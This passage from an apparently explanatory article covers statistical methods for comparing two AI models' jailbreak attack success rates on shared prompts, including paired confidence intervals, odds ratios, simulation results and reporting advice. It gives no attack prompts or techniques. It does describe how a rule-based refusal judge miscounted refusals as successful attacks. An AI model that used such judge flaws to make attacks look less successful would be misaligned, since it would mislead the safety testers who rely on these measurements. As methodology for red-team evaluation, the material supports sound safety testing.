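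However, the formula fails in 13% of these tests because B answers none of the prompts. Almost all the misses occur because the upper limit is too low, which happens in just under 4% of tests instead of the intended 2.5%. As with separate samples, the computed intervals would do much worse if B's true rate were close to zero.

The within-prompt odds ratio has better methods for empty cells, such as the transformed mid-P interval. For the marginal odds ratio, one could adapt Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model for paired data, since it produces draws of both AI models' overall rates, but they tested it only on the difference between the rates.

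### Matching the formula to the test

Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so a tester who uses Woolf's formula and ignores the pairing will usually get an interval that is too wide. This can be harmful in a safety test. In the invented test, only the paired interval excludes 1, so ignoring the pairing would hide evidence that A is more vulnerable.

Ignoring the pairing can also narrow the interval. In Dahir's data, Aya's refusals in the two languages are negatively correlated, so the standard error is 15% larger when the pairing is included. Woolf's formula, which ignores the pairing, gives an interval of 33 to 262 for the marginal odds ratio, while the paired formula gives 28 to 308.

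Even the right paired formula doesn't account for clusters or judge errors. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, a rule-based judge that searched responses for stock refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B, an odds ratio of 3.4. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%, an odds ratio of 1.1. One fault in the rule-based judge was that it recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals such as "I can't" as successful attacks when the model used a curly apostrophe. This happened at least 49 times for Llama-3.1-8B. Such errors can distort both differences and odds ratios, so they aren't a reason to prefer either measure.

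### Five paired intervals for the difference

If the difference had no good paired interval, the odds ratio would have a stronger case. It has several. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that only A answers, $c$ the number that only B answers, and $n$ the total. The paired Wald interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the models disagree on 8 of 100 prompts, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other, the 95% Wald interval for the difference in their rates runs from 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. If the models never disagree, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly suggests that their rates are certain to be equal.

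Two simple adjustments solve that problem. In 2005, Agresti and Min proposed adding 0.5 to each of the four cells and applying the same formula. Bonett and Price instead add 1 to each of the two discordant counts. Both adjustments add two prompts in total, but Bonett and Price count both as disagreements, which makes their interval a little wider.

Tango's score interval calculates a separate standard error for each candidate difference, using the discordant probabilities that best fit the data among those with that difference. The interval includes a candidate if the observed difference is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a candidate of zero, this check is the large-sample McNemar test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant.

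Newcombe's method starts from the Wilson intervals for the two separate rates, which are 4.1% to 15.0% for A and 0.6% to 7.0% for B. The lower limit for the difference combines the distance from A's rate down to its lower limit with the distance from B's rate up to its upper limit:

$$L=\hat p_A-\hat p_B-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2-2r(\hat p_A-l_A)(u_B-\hat p_B)+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2},$$

where $l_A$ and $u_B$ are those limits and $r$ is the correlation between the models' results. The upper limit uses the opposite two distances. Newcombe also shrinks a positive correlation to allow for small samples, here from 0.22 to 0.09. The interval runs from −0.1 to 13.0 points, whereas without the shrinkage it would start at 0.4.

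The next table gives the other four intervals for the invented test. It also gives their exact coverage when the true chances are 7% that only A answers a prompt and 1% that only B does:

| Interval | Invented test, in points | Coverage with 25 prompts | Coverage with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.6 to 11.4 | 83.2% | 93.0% |
| Wald with 0.5 added to each cell | 0.2 to 11.5 | 99.4% | 95.3% |
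| Bonett-Price | −0.1 to 11.9 | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Tango | 0.6 to 12.9 | 99.4% | 94.5% |

With 25 prompts, the Wald interval does badly mainly because 12% of tests have no discordant prompts. The other three intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time. With 100 prompts, all four have close to 95% coverage, but the upper limit is too low in 5.9% of tests for Wald, 3.0% for Bonett-Price and 1.6% for Tango. Tango's interval is therefore the safest of these three for showing how much worse a new model might be.

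Intervals for the difference also stay finite when a cell is empty. Suppose A answers 5 of 50 shared prompts and B answers none. The data put no upper limit on either odds ratio, but Tango's interval for the difference runs from 2.2 to 21.4 percentage points.

A difference in success rates is less informative when both rates are very low. Rates of 0.1% and 0.01% differ by only 0.09 percentage points, yet an attacker who can try thousands of prompts will succeed ten times as often against the weaker model. A ratio is the right summary in that case, but a test with 100 prompts can't measure it. That would require a larger test or more effective prompts.

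### Two simulations with paired AI data

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired tests with 3 to 100 questions. They drew each model's true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew a correlation that was usually positive and averaged one third. For each question, they generated two correlated normal variables, one per model, with means set to match the models' true rates, and counted each value above zero as a success. They measured coverage only for the difference between the rates.

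Their Bayesian method puts a prior on both rates and the correlation, draws 10,000 sets of values from it, and weights each set by how well it fits the data. With few questions, all the frequentist methods had coverage well below the nominal level. The ones they describe for this experiment are the paired Wald interval and the bootstrap, both known to be weak in small samples. The experiment is good evidence against those two, but it does not show that a Bayesian interval is better than Tango's or Bonett and Price's. The simulated data also came from the same prior that the analysis used, as in their other experiments.

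Arawjo's simulations, published with the Python package *evalstats* in September 2026, include these stronger competitors. The simulations cover tests with 15 to 100 items and many combinations of success rate and correlation, some of them deliberately lopsided. In one that resembles a safety test, there is an 8% chance that only the first model succeeds, a 2% chance that both do, and no chance that only the second does. The table gives the results for yes-or-no outcomes across all simulated combinations. "False positives" are intervals that exclude zero when the models are equal, and "power" is the share of real differences for which the interval excludes zero.

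| Interval | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 1.6% | 22.9% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 2.3% | 25.8% |
| Unpaired Wald | 91.7% | 15.0% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

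Arawjo recommends Bonett-Price, together with the mid-P version of McNemar's test, and advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The bootstrap's average coverage was only 88.6% even with 100 items, though it reached 95.5% when Arawjo drew samples of that size from real benchmark results. Dahir's bootstrap intervals are also less worrying than the table suggests, because at least 40 of the 100 requests in each comparison are discordant. For Gemma, the paired Wald interval is 30 to 50 points, almost the same as Dahir's 31 to 50.

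The case for Bonett-Price over the other good methods is weaker than the case against the bootstrap. Arawjo prefers it to the Bayesian interval partly because its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. Each figure comes from 300 simulated data sets, so the gap is only eight data sets. Across hundreds of combinations, even a method with exactly 95% coverage everywhere would have a lowest figure of around 91% by chance. Bonett-Price also has fewer false positives, but every method in the table has a false-positive rate well below the permitted 5%. It also has lower power than Newcombe, Tango or the Bayesian method.

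In the invented safety test, the mid-P McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.039, while the Bonett-Price interval runs from −0.1 to 11.9 points. A tester who followed Arawjo's recommendation would have to explain why a significant difference comes with an interval that includes zero. Arawjo chose the mid-P test partly because it contradicts the interval less often than the alternative, the Wilcoxon test, but the test and the interval can still conflict. Using Tango's interval with the large-sample McNemar test avoids this conflict.

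A more important criticism is that the Bayesian method deteriorates above about 125 items. The likely cause is that it uses only 10,000 draws from the prior. As the sample grows, the data rule out most combinations of rates, so fewer draws receive much weight. At low rates, this could start with fewer items. In the invented test, only about 70 of 10,000 uniformly drawn pairs of rates would fall inside both models' Wilson intervals, and the ends of the Bayesian interval would depend on a few of them. With 1,000 prompts and the same observed rates, only about 6 would fall inside. Using a million draws would take little computing time and fix the problem for most safety tests.

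Both simulations measure only differences, so they don't show how well an odds-ratio interval covers on paired data. Arawjo's real data for comparing models also come mostly from knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, where rates near zero are less common than in jailbreak tests.

### Choosing a summary and printing the counts

For most paired safety tests, the difference in percentage points is the best main result. Readers understand it, and several of its intervals have good coverage and remain finite when a model answers nothing. Tango's interval is a good choice when the upper limit matters or when the report also gives a McNemar test. Bonett-Price is easier to calculate by hand and suits testers who want few false alarms. The difference depends on the mix of prompts, so a report should also give both rates and say how the testers chose the prompts.

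The marginal odds ratio is defensible when readers need to combine the result with tests on separate prompts or compare effects at very different baseline rates. Its interval must account for the covariance between the two models' results, and each model should have given more than a few answers and more than a few refusals. If the rates are low, a ratio of rates gives nearly the same information and is easier to understand.

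A within-prompt odds ratio makes sense when the claim is about how two models respond to the same prompt, or when the analysis is a regression with a baseline for each prompt. The report should label it "within-prompt", since readers will otherwise take it for a comparison of overall rates. The transformed mid-P interval suits small discordant counts. If all the discordant prompts favour one model, the lower limit is still informative, and a report can give it as, for example, "at least 1.5", with no upper limit.

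Whichever summary the testers choose, they should print all four paired counts. For the invented test these are:

- both models answered: 1
- only A answered: 7
- only B answered: 1
- neither answered: 91

These numbers let a reader calculate both rates, their difference, both odds ratios, McNemar's test and every interval in this section. They take little space, as Dahir's tables show, because two refusal rates and two discordant counts determine the rest. If a judge uses a third category, such as "unclear", the table needs nine counts instead of four.

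If a test uses several wordings per request or collects several answers per prompt, even complete counts don't show which results belong together. Readers then need a file with one row per response that lists the request, prompt, model and verdict. The file can identify requests and prompts by code number, so testers can release it even when they have to withhold the text of the prompts and answers.
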